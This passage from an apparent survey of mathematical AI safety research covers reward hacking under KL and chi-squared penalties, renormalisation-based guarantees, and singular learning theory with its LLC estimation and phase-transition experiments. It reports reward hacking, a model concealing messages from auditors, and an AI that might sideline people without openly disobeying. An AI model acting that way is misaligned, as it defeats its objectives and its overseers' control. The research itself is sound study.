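Suppose the error has a heavy-tailed distribution, exceeding t with probability 1/t³. Under the original model, errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average proxy score by at least 10, and its KL divergence from the original model is only 0.15 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses also raises the score by at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The model behaves normally the rest of the time, so the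 true value barely changes. If the probability of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ instead, either policy has a divergence of about 10 nats.

They prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit. This can fail without independence. Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except on mediocre responses, with true values between −1 and 1, where its errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. Selecting for very high scores then mostly finds mediocre responses with large positive errors, so the average true value does not grow without limit.

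To measure the property the theorem identifies, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score tens of thousands of random and model-written texts, and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. The best text from the search was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

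But Gao and colleagues had seen the true reward fall. If reward errors are light-tailed, the independence assumption must fail, and Kwa and colleagues think this is the most likely explanation. They admit that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had them. This diagnosis required both the fitted curves and the theorem, because the curves don't distinguish between possible causes and the theorem doesn't show which kind of error real reward models have.

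### A definition that led to a better penalty

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the most practical result from the definition side. It bases its definition of a proxy on how people choose them. For example, a traffic engineer might reward average speed because, with ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The paper therefore defines a proxy as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is positive under some base policy, such as ordinary driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy.

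In a traffic simulation, self-driving cars that maximised average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Average speed had correlated with how well traffic moved overall, but only in the situations that human drivers produce.

The definition supports a theorem. Measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations, and let χ² be the average, over what the new policy does, of how many times more often it does each thing than the base policy, minus 1. If the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does, then

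true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is guaranteed to be at least 0.41 when χ² is 1.25. When χ² is 5, the lower bound falls to −0.43, so improvement is no longer guaranteed.

The formula also works for the proxy with one bad option in a million. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1, the proxy's correlation with them is 0.995. A policy that always picks the bad option has a √χ² of about 1,000. The subtracted term is then about 99.5 standard deviations, which cancels the proxy's entire apparent gain. The same policy's KL divergence is only 13.8 nats.

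Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising χ² divergence instead of KL divergence, and comparing how often policies reach each situation as well as how they act there. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose actions close to the base policy's, but left patients with blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

In that simulation the base policy scored −72.6. Optimising the proxy produced a score of −599 without a penalty and −73.4 with the usual KL penalty on actions. The new penalty raised this to −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing situations, and switching from KL to χ² raised the score only from 16.81 to 16.94. Researchers who experimented only on chatbots would have had little reason to look for the new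 penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, but a developer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength this way. The theorem suggests a strength, but it depends on r, which is also unknown. However, the new penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) build on this definition in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They find which of the true rewards with correlation r to the proxy would be worst for a given policy, and train the policy to do well even under that one. Their bound is tighter, guaranteeing 0.5 instead of the earlier 0.41. In their experiments, the resulting policies had better worst-case scores than those from the earlier method, and their scores varied less as the correlation changed. The guarantee does not cover situations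 that the base policy never reaches, because a correlation measured under that policy does not limit the reward there.

### Average-case and worst-case claims

Supporters of average-case theory can cite Skalse and colleagues' theorem as an example of what is wrong with worst-case reasoning. The theorem requires a proxy to be right about every pair of policies, including policies that no training process would find, so almost no proxy passes. Gao and colleagues' curves are less rigorous but much more useful for deciding when to stop training.

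That argument works for ordinary mistakes, since hardly anyone will mind if a chatbot gives a poor answer once in ten million requests. It doesn't work for mistakes that can't be undone, or that somebody is looking for. An attacker who can try millions of prompts doesn't sample them from the distribution used in testing.

Laidlaw's and Liu's results suggest a way to narrow the disagreement. They give a worst-case guarantee over every true reward with a given correlation to the proxy, a class small enough for the guarantee to be useful. The guarantee applies only if the real reward belongs to that class. Checking this requires measurement, as it did for the tails of reward models, and physics-style researchers are well placed to do it. But a correlation is estimated by averaging over familiar cases, so the estimate can't show that the class is still the right one once the system encounters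 unfamiliar cases.

### Guarantees from renormalisation

Some physicists hope to get worst-case guarantees from their own methods. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose using renormalisation to work out which details of a network an auditor can safely ignore. They worry that dangerous behaviour may hide in details that look like noise, as when a model conceals a message in words that seem random.

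An auditor would start with some measurable behaviour, such as how often a model obeys unauthorised users, and decide how much error to tolerate. The method would then sort the network's features by how much they affect that behaviour at a chosen level of detail, keep the important ones and discard the rest. The crucial step is to show that, given the features that remain, no change confined to the discarded details can alter the behaviour by more than ε. Greenspan and colleagues call this separation of scales.

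A bound of this kind would satisfy the assumption of the 2ε argument, because it limits the error everywhere and not just on average. However long an optimiser searched the discarded details, it could gain at most a small, known amount.

Physicists can prove separation of scales for some systems because each part interacts mainly with its neighbours, so small disturbances have little effect far away. Even in physics, this depends on how the theorist simplifies the system. If they remove magnets from a flat sheet in a naive way, the exact description of the remaining magnets includes long-range interactions. For neural networks, researchers have not yet agreed on what it means for parts to be close to each other.

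So far Greenspan and colleagues have a research plan and a survey of earlier work, but no guarantee for any trained network. The survey includes some suggestive examples. Some image generators start from pure noise and settle the overall composition before the textures. Sparse autoencoders with more features split a general "scientist" feature into separate ones for Einstein and Turing. These examples show that networks organise information at several levels of detail, but they are far from showing that the finer levels can't affect behaviour.

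The researchers plan to build a toy model of renormalisation, probably a network trained on artificial data whose layers of structure they already know. They expect to prove separation of scales in such restricted settings first. They also plan a general tool for extracting features at different levels of detail from real models, which they hope will eventually outperform sparse autoencoders. They acknowledge that the tool may need too much computation for the largest models and that guarantees may weaken outside idealised cases. Physics also gives a reason for caution, because some quantities, called dangerously irrelevant, shrink as the description gets coarser but still affect large-scale behaviour.

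In a footnote, Greenspan and colleagues describe a strict bound on the discarded details as ideal, but think a probabilistic one is what they can reasonably achieve. This is the biggest difficulty, because a probabilistic bound may allow rare exceptions, and a strong optimiser searches for those. The researchers propose to test their methods by altering the discarded parts of a network and checking that its behaviour stays within the error budget. If the alterations are random, passing this test is only an average-case result. Deliberately searching for the most damaging alteration would be a much better test, although failing to find one that exceeds the budget wouldn't prove that none exists.

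## Singular learning theory: from theorem to measurement

Greenspan and colleagues want to know which details of a network can change without affecting its behaviour. Singular learning theory (SLT) deals with a simpler version of this problem, which is how many parameter settings do nearly as well as a given one. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian statistics, where its main results are theorems. Alignment researchers now apply it to networks trained by non-Bayesian methods.

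### Many parameters for one function

Gradient descent produces a single setting of the parameters, whereas a Bayesian learner gives every possible setting a weight. The initial weights are called the prior. When data arrive, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability of the data under that setting, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The new weights are called the posterior. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time, and the prior gives each possibility a weight of 0.5. Three heads in a row have a probability of 0.125 if the coin is fair and 0.729 if it is biased, so the posterior gives the biased coin a weight of about 0.85.

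The same rule works for networks. Let Lₙ(w) be the loss of the parameters w on n training examples, defined as the average of −log(probability the network gave to the example), with natural logarithms. The network then gave the whole dataset a probability of e^(−nLₙ(w)), so

posterior weight of w ∝ prior weight of w × e^(−nLₙ(w))

If one setting's loss is 0.01 higher than another's, its relative weight falls by a factor of e for every 100 examples, or about 22,000 after 1,000 examples. But a region of settings with slightly higher loss can have more total weight than a lower-loss region if it is much larger.

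Classical statistics has a simple way to calculate the size of such regions. It assumes that a model is regular, which means that no two settings give the same function and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from the best setting. Neural networks are not regular. In the tiny network f(x) = w₂w₁x, doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the function unchanged. If the correct output is always zero, every setting with w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0 is perfect, so the best settings form two crossing lines instead of a single point. In larger networks, for example, if all the weights on a neuron's output are zero, the weights on its inputs can take any values without changing the function.

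Models like this are called singular. Watanabe (2012) writes in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* that models with layers or hidden variables are generally singular, including many that statisticians used long before deep learning.

### The learning coefficient

Choose a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. SLT describes how fast this volume shrinks as ε does. Here are three examples in which every parameter lies between −1 and 1 and the formula gives the excess loss:

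- **w².** The excess loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2). The exponent is 1/2.
- **w⁴.** This valley has a flatter bottom. Now w can be anywhere between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4), and the exponent is 1/4.
- **(w₁w₂)².** This is the tiny network whose correct output is zero. The good settings form a cross-shaped region around the two axes, with an area of 4ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The exponent is 1/2 again, but there is also a logarithm.

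With ε = 0.0001, the good settings make up 1% of the range for w², 10% for w⁴ and 5.6% for (w₁w₂)². For a regular two-parameter model, such as w₁² + w₂², they make up only 0.008%.

Watanabe proved that under certain conditions the volume always has the form

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for small ε, where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The first two examples have m = 1 and the third has m = 2. In a regular model with d parameters, λ = d/2 and m = 1. In singular models λ is at most d/2 and often much smaller. When m is 1, λ also has a meaning in terms of information, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, point out: it is the number of extra bits needed to specify the good settings when the tolerance is halved.

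The proof relies on a 1964 theorem by Heisuke Hironaka, which implies that a suitable change of variables turns any excess loss in a very broad class into a product of even powers, like the third example. When no change of variables is needed, a factor w^(2k) contributes a candidate exponent of 1/(2k). The smallest candidate is λ, and m is the number of factors that tie for it. For w₁²w₂⁴ the candidates are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. When one is needed, the change of variables stretches volumes, and the rule has to correct for this. Watanabe works through a small neural network with three parameters and an excess loss of (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. The network's learning coefficient is 3/4, half that of a regular three-parameter model.

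Lau and colleagues apply the same definition to the neighbourhood of a single solution, w*, and call the exponent the local learning coefficient (LLC). They prove that smooth, reversible changes of variables don't affect it. Such changes can affect curvature, an older measure of how flat a solution is. For example, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 can leave a network's function unchanged while greatly altering the curvature. The definition also has independent support, since algebraic geometers already knew λ as the "real log canonical threshold".

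Researchers often call a solution with a low LLC simple, but this means only that a particular model can represent it easily. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter model that computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ copies its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for the copying function and only 1/16 for the random table. Their example is artificial, and they suspect that in real networks a low LLC goes with simplicity in a more ordinary sense.

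### The free-energy formula

The Bayesian free energy, Fₙ, measures how badly a model predicted the data. It is −log of the probability that the model gave to all n examples, averaged over the prior. Watanabe's central theorem gives its value for large n:

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Rₙ

- **nLₙ(w₀)** is the total loss of the best setting, w₀. It grows in proportion to the amount of data.
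- **λ log n** is a penalty for complexity. It grows much more slowly.
- **(m − 1) log log n** reduces the penalty slightly when the multiplicity is above 1.
- **Rₙ** is a random remainder that depends on the sample. Its distribution settles down as n grows, so it eventually matters less than the other terms.

The penalty comes from the volume formula. Two settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n are hard to tell apart using n examples, because the factor e^(−nε) is then close to 1. Most of the posterior's weight is therefore on settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. Putting ε = 1/n into the formula gives a volume of roughly n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), and taking −log gives the two middle terms. For a million examples, they add up to 13.8 in a regular model with two parameters, but only 4.3 for (w₁w₂)².

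The same coefficient determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety* that if some setting of the model's parameters matches the true distribution exactly, the average KL divergence between the truth and the learner's predictions is about λ/n. λ replaces the number of parameters used in older bounds, and it can be far smaller.

### When the posterior switches

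The formula also works for separate regions of parameter space, so it can be used to compare two solutions. Suppose one is simpler and the other more accurate. Let ΔL be the gap in loss and Δλ the gap in learning coefficient. Ignoring the smaller terms,

log(odds in favour of the simpler solution) = Δλ log n − nΔL

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that the simpler solution has more posterior weight as long as n/log n is less than Δλ/ΔL. If ΔL is 0.01 and Δλ is 5, n/log n reaches this ratio, 500, at about n = 4,170. Around that point the posterior switches suddenly to the more complex solution, a change called a phase transition. At 1,000 examples the simpler solution is about 45 billion times as probable as the more complex one. It is still 100 times as probable at 3,640 examples, but at 4,690 the more complex one is 100 times as probable.

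These numbers give only an approximate switching point, because the omitted terms can move it. If those terms favoured the simpler solution by a constant 5, the switch would come more than 500 examples later.

The worry for alignment is that the simpler solution may be a shortcut, as with the network that obeys polite requests instead of authorised users. If a few polite requests in the training data come from unauthorised users and should be refused, the intended rule has the lower loss. A Bayesian learner may still put nearly all its weight on obeying polite requests until it has seen enough examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that training can fail to produce the intended behaviour even when the data specify it perfectly.

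If politeness and authorisation always coincide in the data, ΔL is zero, and more data of the same kind increase the odds in favour of the simpler rule. With a Δλ of 5, ten times as many examples multiply those odds by 100,000. This makes things worse if the intended rule is the more complex one. The theory does not guarantee that the intended rule is simpler, so researchers have to measure the coefficients to find out.

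### Estimating the LLC

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly for only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for any polynomial in two variables. Mathematicians also have a formula for deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by one matrix after another. For anything like a language model, researchers have to estimate the LLC.

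Lau and colleagues do this by shaking the parameters around a solution w* and measuring how much the loss rises. Their formula is

λ̂(w*) = nβ × (average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n

The average is over a modified posterior in which the loss counts for only β times as much as usual. Physicists call β an inverse temperature, so a small β corresponds to a high temperature. The formula works because, if the volume grows as ε^λ, the average excess loss is λ/t, where t = nβ, and multiplying by t gives λ. For example, if the excess loss is w², the weighting e^(−tw²) is a bell curve on which the average of w² is 1/(2t), which gives λ = 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the average is 1/(4t), which gives λ = 1/4. Watanabe had proved that this choice of β gives the right leading terms of the free energy, even when the true distribution is unknown.

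Watanabe's average covers the whole parameter space, but Lau and colleagues want the value near one solution, w*. They add a localising term, γ/2 times the squared distance from w*, which reduces the weight of distant settings. If γ is too large, this term outweighs the loss and the estimate no longer reflects the network. If γ is too small, the search can drift to a different solution. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the term as ad hoc and proposes a measure of volume that doesn't need it.

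Nobody can average over every setting of a large network, so researchers collect a sample using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start at w*.
2. Estimate the slope of the loss from a small random batch of training examples.
3. Change the parameters by (η/2)[γ(w* − w) − nβ∇L(w)], where η is the step size, and add random noise with variance η to each one.
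4. Repeat this thousands of times, and discard the early steps, before the loss has levelled off.
5. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and the estimates closely followed the values from the exact formula. That formula gives the lowest coefficient among a network's best solutions, which may differ from the coefficient at the solution they measured. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, improved the test by constructing solutions whose own LLCs they could calculate.

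### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

No theorem yet connects this mathematics to the way developers train networks. Watanabe's results are about a posterior over all settings, whereas gradient descent follows one path from one starting point. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that, as training goes on, gradient descent favours the solutions that a Bayesian posterior would favour with more and more data. Hoogland told Filan, in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, that much of the research checks whether the Bayesian predictions carry over to gradient descent.

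The best theoretical support comes from Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, which studies noisy gradient descent among parameter settings that already have zero loss. One example is the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero on both axes. Except where the axes cross, the LLC is 1/4 on the line w₂ = 0 and 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0. If the parameters start on the line w₁ = 0, they can move along it without changing the loss, but noise keeps pushing w₁ slightly away from zero, where the loss slopes towards the crossing. Larsson's heuristic calculation gives a pull towards the crossing that gets stronger as the parameters approach it. Once they arrive, they move along the line w₂ = 0, which has the lower LLC, and never leave it.

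Larsson proves a general result that suggests the same behaviour, but does not prove that the whole process converges to it. The result also assumes a vanishingly small step size, noise equally strong in every direction, and a loss without kinks. Real training noise is stronger in some directions than others, and many networks use functions with kinks. So far, this is only a plausible mechanism for a preference for low LLCs.

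### Large samples and real networks

Watanabe's formula describes what happens as n grows without limit. One of its conditions concerns how much the log-probabilities vary near the best settings. The condition holds if the model is regular or can represent the true distribution exactly, but in general it fails for a singular model that can't represent that distribution. A language model is singular, and it is hard to believe that any setting of its parameters reproduces the distribution of human writing exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data, and they conjecture, but do not prove, that their localising term gives the true LLC.

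Estimates of the learning coefficient can converge very slowly. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) tests estimators on u² and u²v², which both have a learning coefficient of 1/2. At t = 10,000, even perfect sampling would give about 0.43 for u²v², because the volume formula for u²v² contains a logarithm. By Cai's formula, with the same localising width, t would have to be about 10⁴¹, larger than any dataset will ever be, to bring the estimate within 0.01 of 1/2.

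Small errors in the loss matter too. At t = 10,000, setting the baseline loss too low by 0.001 adds 10 to the estimate, which is 20 times the correct answer in these examples.

Another difficulty is that the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, but researchers often track it during training, before the network has reached one. Levine lists finding a suitable replacement for other points as an open problem. The true coefficient can't be negative, but when Cai applied the standard estimator to five small image classifiers after their first pass through the data, it averaged −3,161 because its random steps had found settings with a lower loss than the starting point. Between the 40th and 100th passes, the estimate rose if Cai used the current network's loss as the baseline, but fell if he used the lowest loss found nearby. Someone looking for phase transitions in such a curve could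 therefore mistake an effect of the baseline for a change in the network.

### Whether the sampler works

Even if the formula is right, SGLD may not sample from the distribution the formula requires. The usual convergence proofs assume that the gradient of the loss grows at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that this assumption fails for deep linear networks with two or more layers.

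The loss w⁴, whose slope is 4w³, shows what can go wrong. If noise carries the parameter to w = 10, a gradient step of size 0.01 moves it to −30, and the next moves it to 1,050. With the loss w², the first step would move it only to 9.8. The localising term doesn't remove this problem, because its pull grows only in proportion to distance.

In practice the sampler usually stays close enough to w* to avoid such jumps, and nobody has explained exactly why. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on networks with known LLCs. Plain SGLD was accurate on average at some step sizes, but many of its runs at those sizes failed numerically. A version that adapts the step size to each parameter was accurate over a wider range. On a small language model, where the true LLC is unknown, they found that plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates without any warning sign, while the adaptive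 version failed obviously when they set the step size too high. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses an adaptive sampler of this kind for language models.

SLT therefore has theorems at its core, but applying it involves physics-style modelling. The definition of λ is as exact as Turing's definition of computation, and the free-energy formula follows from stated assumptions. An LLC estimate for a trained network is more like the pendulum formula, but it is not a controlled approximation. For a language model, nobody can yet bound the error or name a step that is sure to reduce it. Lau and colleagues therefore trust comparisons between similar networks more than the absolute numbers. Experiments are needed to determine whether those comparisons reveal anything about a network's behaviour.

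## What singular learning theory has delivered for alignment

Researchers have estimated LLCs in increasingly difficult cases, from networks whose true coefficients mathematicians can calculate to language models and agents that learn by trial and error. In some of these experiments they made a prediction before measuring, but in others they looked for an explanation afterwards, which is weaker evidence for the theory.

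### Networks with known coefficients

Estimates of the local learning coefficient are easiest to check in deep linear networks, where an exact formula gives the true value. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, first showed that the estimates match this formula. The estimates were also accurate at solutions found by gradient descent, which are the ones researchers work with in practice.

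Rescaling neighbouring layers in opposite directions doesn't change the true LLC. In small nonlinear networks, it didn't change the estimated LLC either, even when the rescaling ranged over eight orders of magnitude, but Furman and Lau had to set the sampler's step sizes by hand to match each rescaling.

A deep linear network that starts from small weights learns in steps, picking up one independent pattern in the data at a time. At each step the loss dropped and the estimated LLC rose. These steps are obvious from the loss alone, so the estimate wasn't needed to find them. Furman and Lau say nobody can check the estimates for nonlinear networks of realistic size against true values until mathematicians make substantial progress.

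### From pentagon to hexagon

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory's account of phase transitions. It studied a small network that compresses six inputs, only one of which is above zero at a time, into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the original six. In effect, the network represents each input by an arrow in a plane. In one arrangement, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, all six point to the corners of a hexagon. The slope of the loss is zero at both arrangements.

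The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7. The hexagon has a lower loss, 0.04819, but a higher LLC, 8.5. The posterior should therefore favour the pentagon when there are few examples and switch to the hexagon when there are enough. The two are equally probable when

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

where 0.02055 is the gap in loss and 1.5 the gap in LLC. The constant comes from the prior, which favours small weights, because the hexagon needs larger ones. The solution is n = 601. Without the constant it would be about 445.

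When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700 examples. This is strong evidence for the formula, because they calculated all the numbers in it from the model instead of fitting them to the experiment. The result also shows that a formula for very large n can work at a few hundred examples, at least in a network this small.

By the same equation, the hexagon is about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon with 1,000 examples. But when Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples by gradient descent, they never saw one move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that such a move may be very unlikely at any one step, for instance because the path between the two arrangements crosses a region of high loss.

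They did see other jumps, such as from a square to a pentagon, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC. They therefore proposed a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which every jump in training has a matching phase transition in the posterior, but a phase transition need not have a matching jump. Their calculations supported this for six of the eight kinds of jump they observed and were inconclusive for the other two. Some of the LLC estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient, but the estimates still ranked the arrangements in the right order.

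The missing jump matters for alignment because, if the intended behaviour is the hexagon, a developer could supply more than enough data for a Bayesian learner to find it and still get a network stuck at the pentagon.

### Stages in small transformers

Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its components include attention heads, each of which determines how much the network draws on each earlier token.

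Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages wherever the curve briefly levelled off, and found five:

- **Steps 0 to 900.** The model learned which token tends to follow which.
- **Steps 900 to 6,500.** It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use the positions of tokens.
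- **Steps 6,500 to 8,500.** Some heads began to attend to the previous token.
- **Steps 8,500 to 17,000.** Other heads joined them to form an induction circuit, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Okafor" has already appeared, the circuit makes "Okafor" a likely continuation the next time the model reads "Mrs".
- **Step 17,000 onwards.** Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change.

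The theory had suggested that there would be stages, but not how many, when they would come, or what the model would learn in each. Hoogland and colleagues marked the stage boundaries first and then searched for changes in the model that coincided with them. A researcher with enough measurements to choose from can find something changing in almost any stretch of training, so these matches are less convincing than the switch at 601. However, models trained from other random starting points had similar stages, so the stages weren't a fluke of one run.

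Their other model had about 50,000 parameters. It was given pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000 it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Changes like this worry safety researchers because the average loss doesn't reveal them. The LLC curve marked the start of this period, while standard measures of curvature showed no clear boundaries. But the curve didn't show what was going wrong, which Hoogland and colleagues found by testing the model on large inputs.

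The estimated LLC fell during this period, and also during the language model's third stage. In the usual account of phase transitions, the LLC rises as the loss drops, so that account doesn't cover these stages. A network can also lower its free energy by becoming simpler at the same loss, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full explanation is an open problem. They suspect that part of the fall in the smaller model came from weights that shrank to zero, which left the output insensitive to many other parameters.

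### Looking at one component at a time

A single number for a whole network can't show which part has changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) made the measurement more specific by letting the sampler vary only the weights of one attention head and by measuring the loss on a chosen kind of text.

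They used the same language model and predicted how its heads' LLCs on computer code would differ from those on ordinary text. Heads that continue earlier patterns should have higher LLCs on code, because code repeats names and syntax. Heads that had memorised phrases rare in code should have lower LLCs on code. Both predictions were correct.

The two induction heads had nearly identical LLCs on the full training data, but one had a much higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues inferred that this head specialised in patterns common in code. To test this, they disabled each head in turn. The text on which predictions worsened most without this head contained more punctuation and special characters.

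They also found a previously undescribed circuit that helps to predict multigrams, common sequences of tokens that may have other tokens in between. They used a one-layer transformer to generate text containing only the simpler multigrams that such a network can learn. On this text, the LLCs of first-layer multigram heads began to fall partway through the larger model's training, while those of second-layer heads rose. This suggested that the first-layer heads were shifting from simple patterns to more complicated ones computed jointly with the second layer. Evidence from other interpretability methods supported this interpretation.

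This is the clearest case of the LLC helping researchers discover a mechanism. The mechanism is not particularly important for safety, and they found it in a model small enough to check by other methods. Like Lau and colleagues, Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the estimates more than the absolute numbers.

### How a network responds to its data

Since 2025 the same researchers have moved from asking how complex a component is to asking how it depends on the training data. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced a measure called a susceptibility, borrowed from physics. A magnet's susceptibility is how much its magnetisation changes in response to a small external field. In the paper, the "field" is a small change in the mix of training text, and the response is a change in how freely a component's weights can vary without raising the loss.

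Suppose an attention head has a single weight v, and half of the training tokens are type A. Moving v away from zero adds 2v² to the loss on type A tokens and nothing on the others, so the average loss rises by v². With nβ = 10 in the sampling formula, v² averages 0.05. If type A rises to 60% of tokens, the increase in average loss becomes 1.2v², and the average of v² falls to 0.0417. The susceptibility gives a straight-line prediction of 0.04, which is close. If every token is type A, the true value is 0.025, but the straight line predicts zero. Susceptibilities are therefore reliable only for small changes in the data.

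Researchers can measure a susceptibility without retraining the network. The sampler varies the weights around their trained values, and the researcher calculates how closely the loss on a chosen token rises and falls with the loss due to the component. Each token has its own susceptibility for each component. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) shows that this susceptibility is proportional to the effect of making the token slightly more common in the training data.

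In the 3-million-parameter model, the resulting table of tokens and heads separated the induction heads from those that predict multigrams. Researchers have also used susceptibilities to sort tokens into clusters. About half of the clusters from a 14-million-parameter language model matched features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a related 70-million-parameter model. The two methods differ enough that this is useful evidence that both detect something real, but it doesn't explain the other half of the clusters.

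Bayesian influence functions, which Kreer and colleagues introduced in 2025, use a similar calculation to estimate how much a training example affects a prediction. Older influence functions divide by the curvature of the loss, which fails in flat directions, where the curvature is zero. The Bayesian version measures how the loss on the training example and the loss on the prediction vary together as the sampler moves around the trained weights. This could help developers trace an unwanted answer to the data behind it.

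### Why the data matter for alignment

These experiments bear on the argument by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues that, for alignment, developers need to understand how data determine a network's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour. They argue this because networks with equal training loss can behave differently in new situations, as in the example of the polite requests, and because developers influence the computation inside a network only indirectly, through the data.

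They think the problem gets worse as the instructions for an AI get longer. Even if thousands of pages of rules and examples together specify exactly one way to behave, they probably also allow shortcuts that are simpler and satisfy nearly all of them. Companies then often compress models to run on phones or robots, trading some accuracy for simplicity, which could favour the shortcuts again.

Some patterns in human data may be accurate but dangerous for an AI to copy. If an AI learned that it makes better decisions than people, it might begin to sideline them without openly disobeying. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also cite evidence that current safety training is easy to undo, which suggests that the training makes only shallow changes.

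A preference for simplicity can also favour the behaviour most people would want. Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a limited set of linear rules. For some sizes of the set, the network first learned a general method that also worked for new rules, then with further training switched to one tailored to the rules it had seen. The general method was the simpler of the two, as measured by estimated LLC. Other researchers had already observed this switch, and Carroll and colleagues used SLT to explain it.

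The argument's premises are hard to dispute, but its conclusion is less certain because developers might instead monitor a system closely, restrict what it can do, or find another way to inspect it. The conclusion is easier to defend as a claim about what would give developers confidence in advance.

### Choosing data to shape a network

If researchers can calculate how a change in the data will affect a network's structure, they should also be able to work backwards from the structure they want. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried this. Let χ be the table of susceptibilities, dh a small change in the data, and dμ the resulting change in structure. Then

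dμ = χ dh, and so dh = χ†dμ

where χ† is a kind of inverse that picks out the smallest change in the data that will do the job. If no available change would produce the desired structure, it gives the closest approximation.

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the small language model. They retrained the model with different weights on the tokens that the susceptibilities had tied most closely to the circuit, four times for each weighting. Giving these tokens no weight almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. Quadrupling their weight made it form sooner, and the model often ended up with three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. Wang and Murfet had predicted the direction of both effects. This is only a modest success for the theory, because removing the examples that reward a skill is an obvious way to stop a network from learning it.

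Their other experiment is more interesting because it reproduces the problem of the polite requests. They trained small transformers to judge whether sequences of brackets are correctly nested, as (()()) is. A network can fit the training data by learning the nesting rule or by only checking that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The two rules give different answers only on sequences such as )(, which the training data did not include. The 100 networks trained on the original data averaged 31% accuracy on such sequences because most had learned only to compare the counts.

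Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the LLC of each solution. They predicted that "almost nested" sequences, which are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, would raise the LLC of the nesting solution and so make the counting solution more common. The LLC rose as predicted. When they trained 100 new networks with more of these sequences, every network learned the counting solution, and average accuracy fell to 0.4%.

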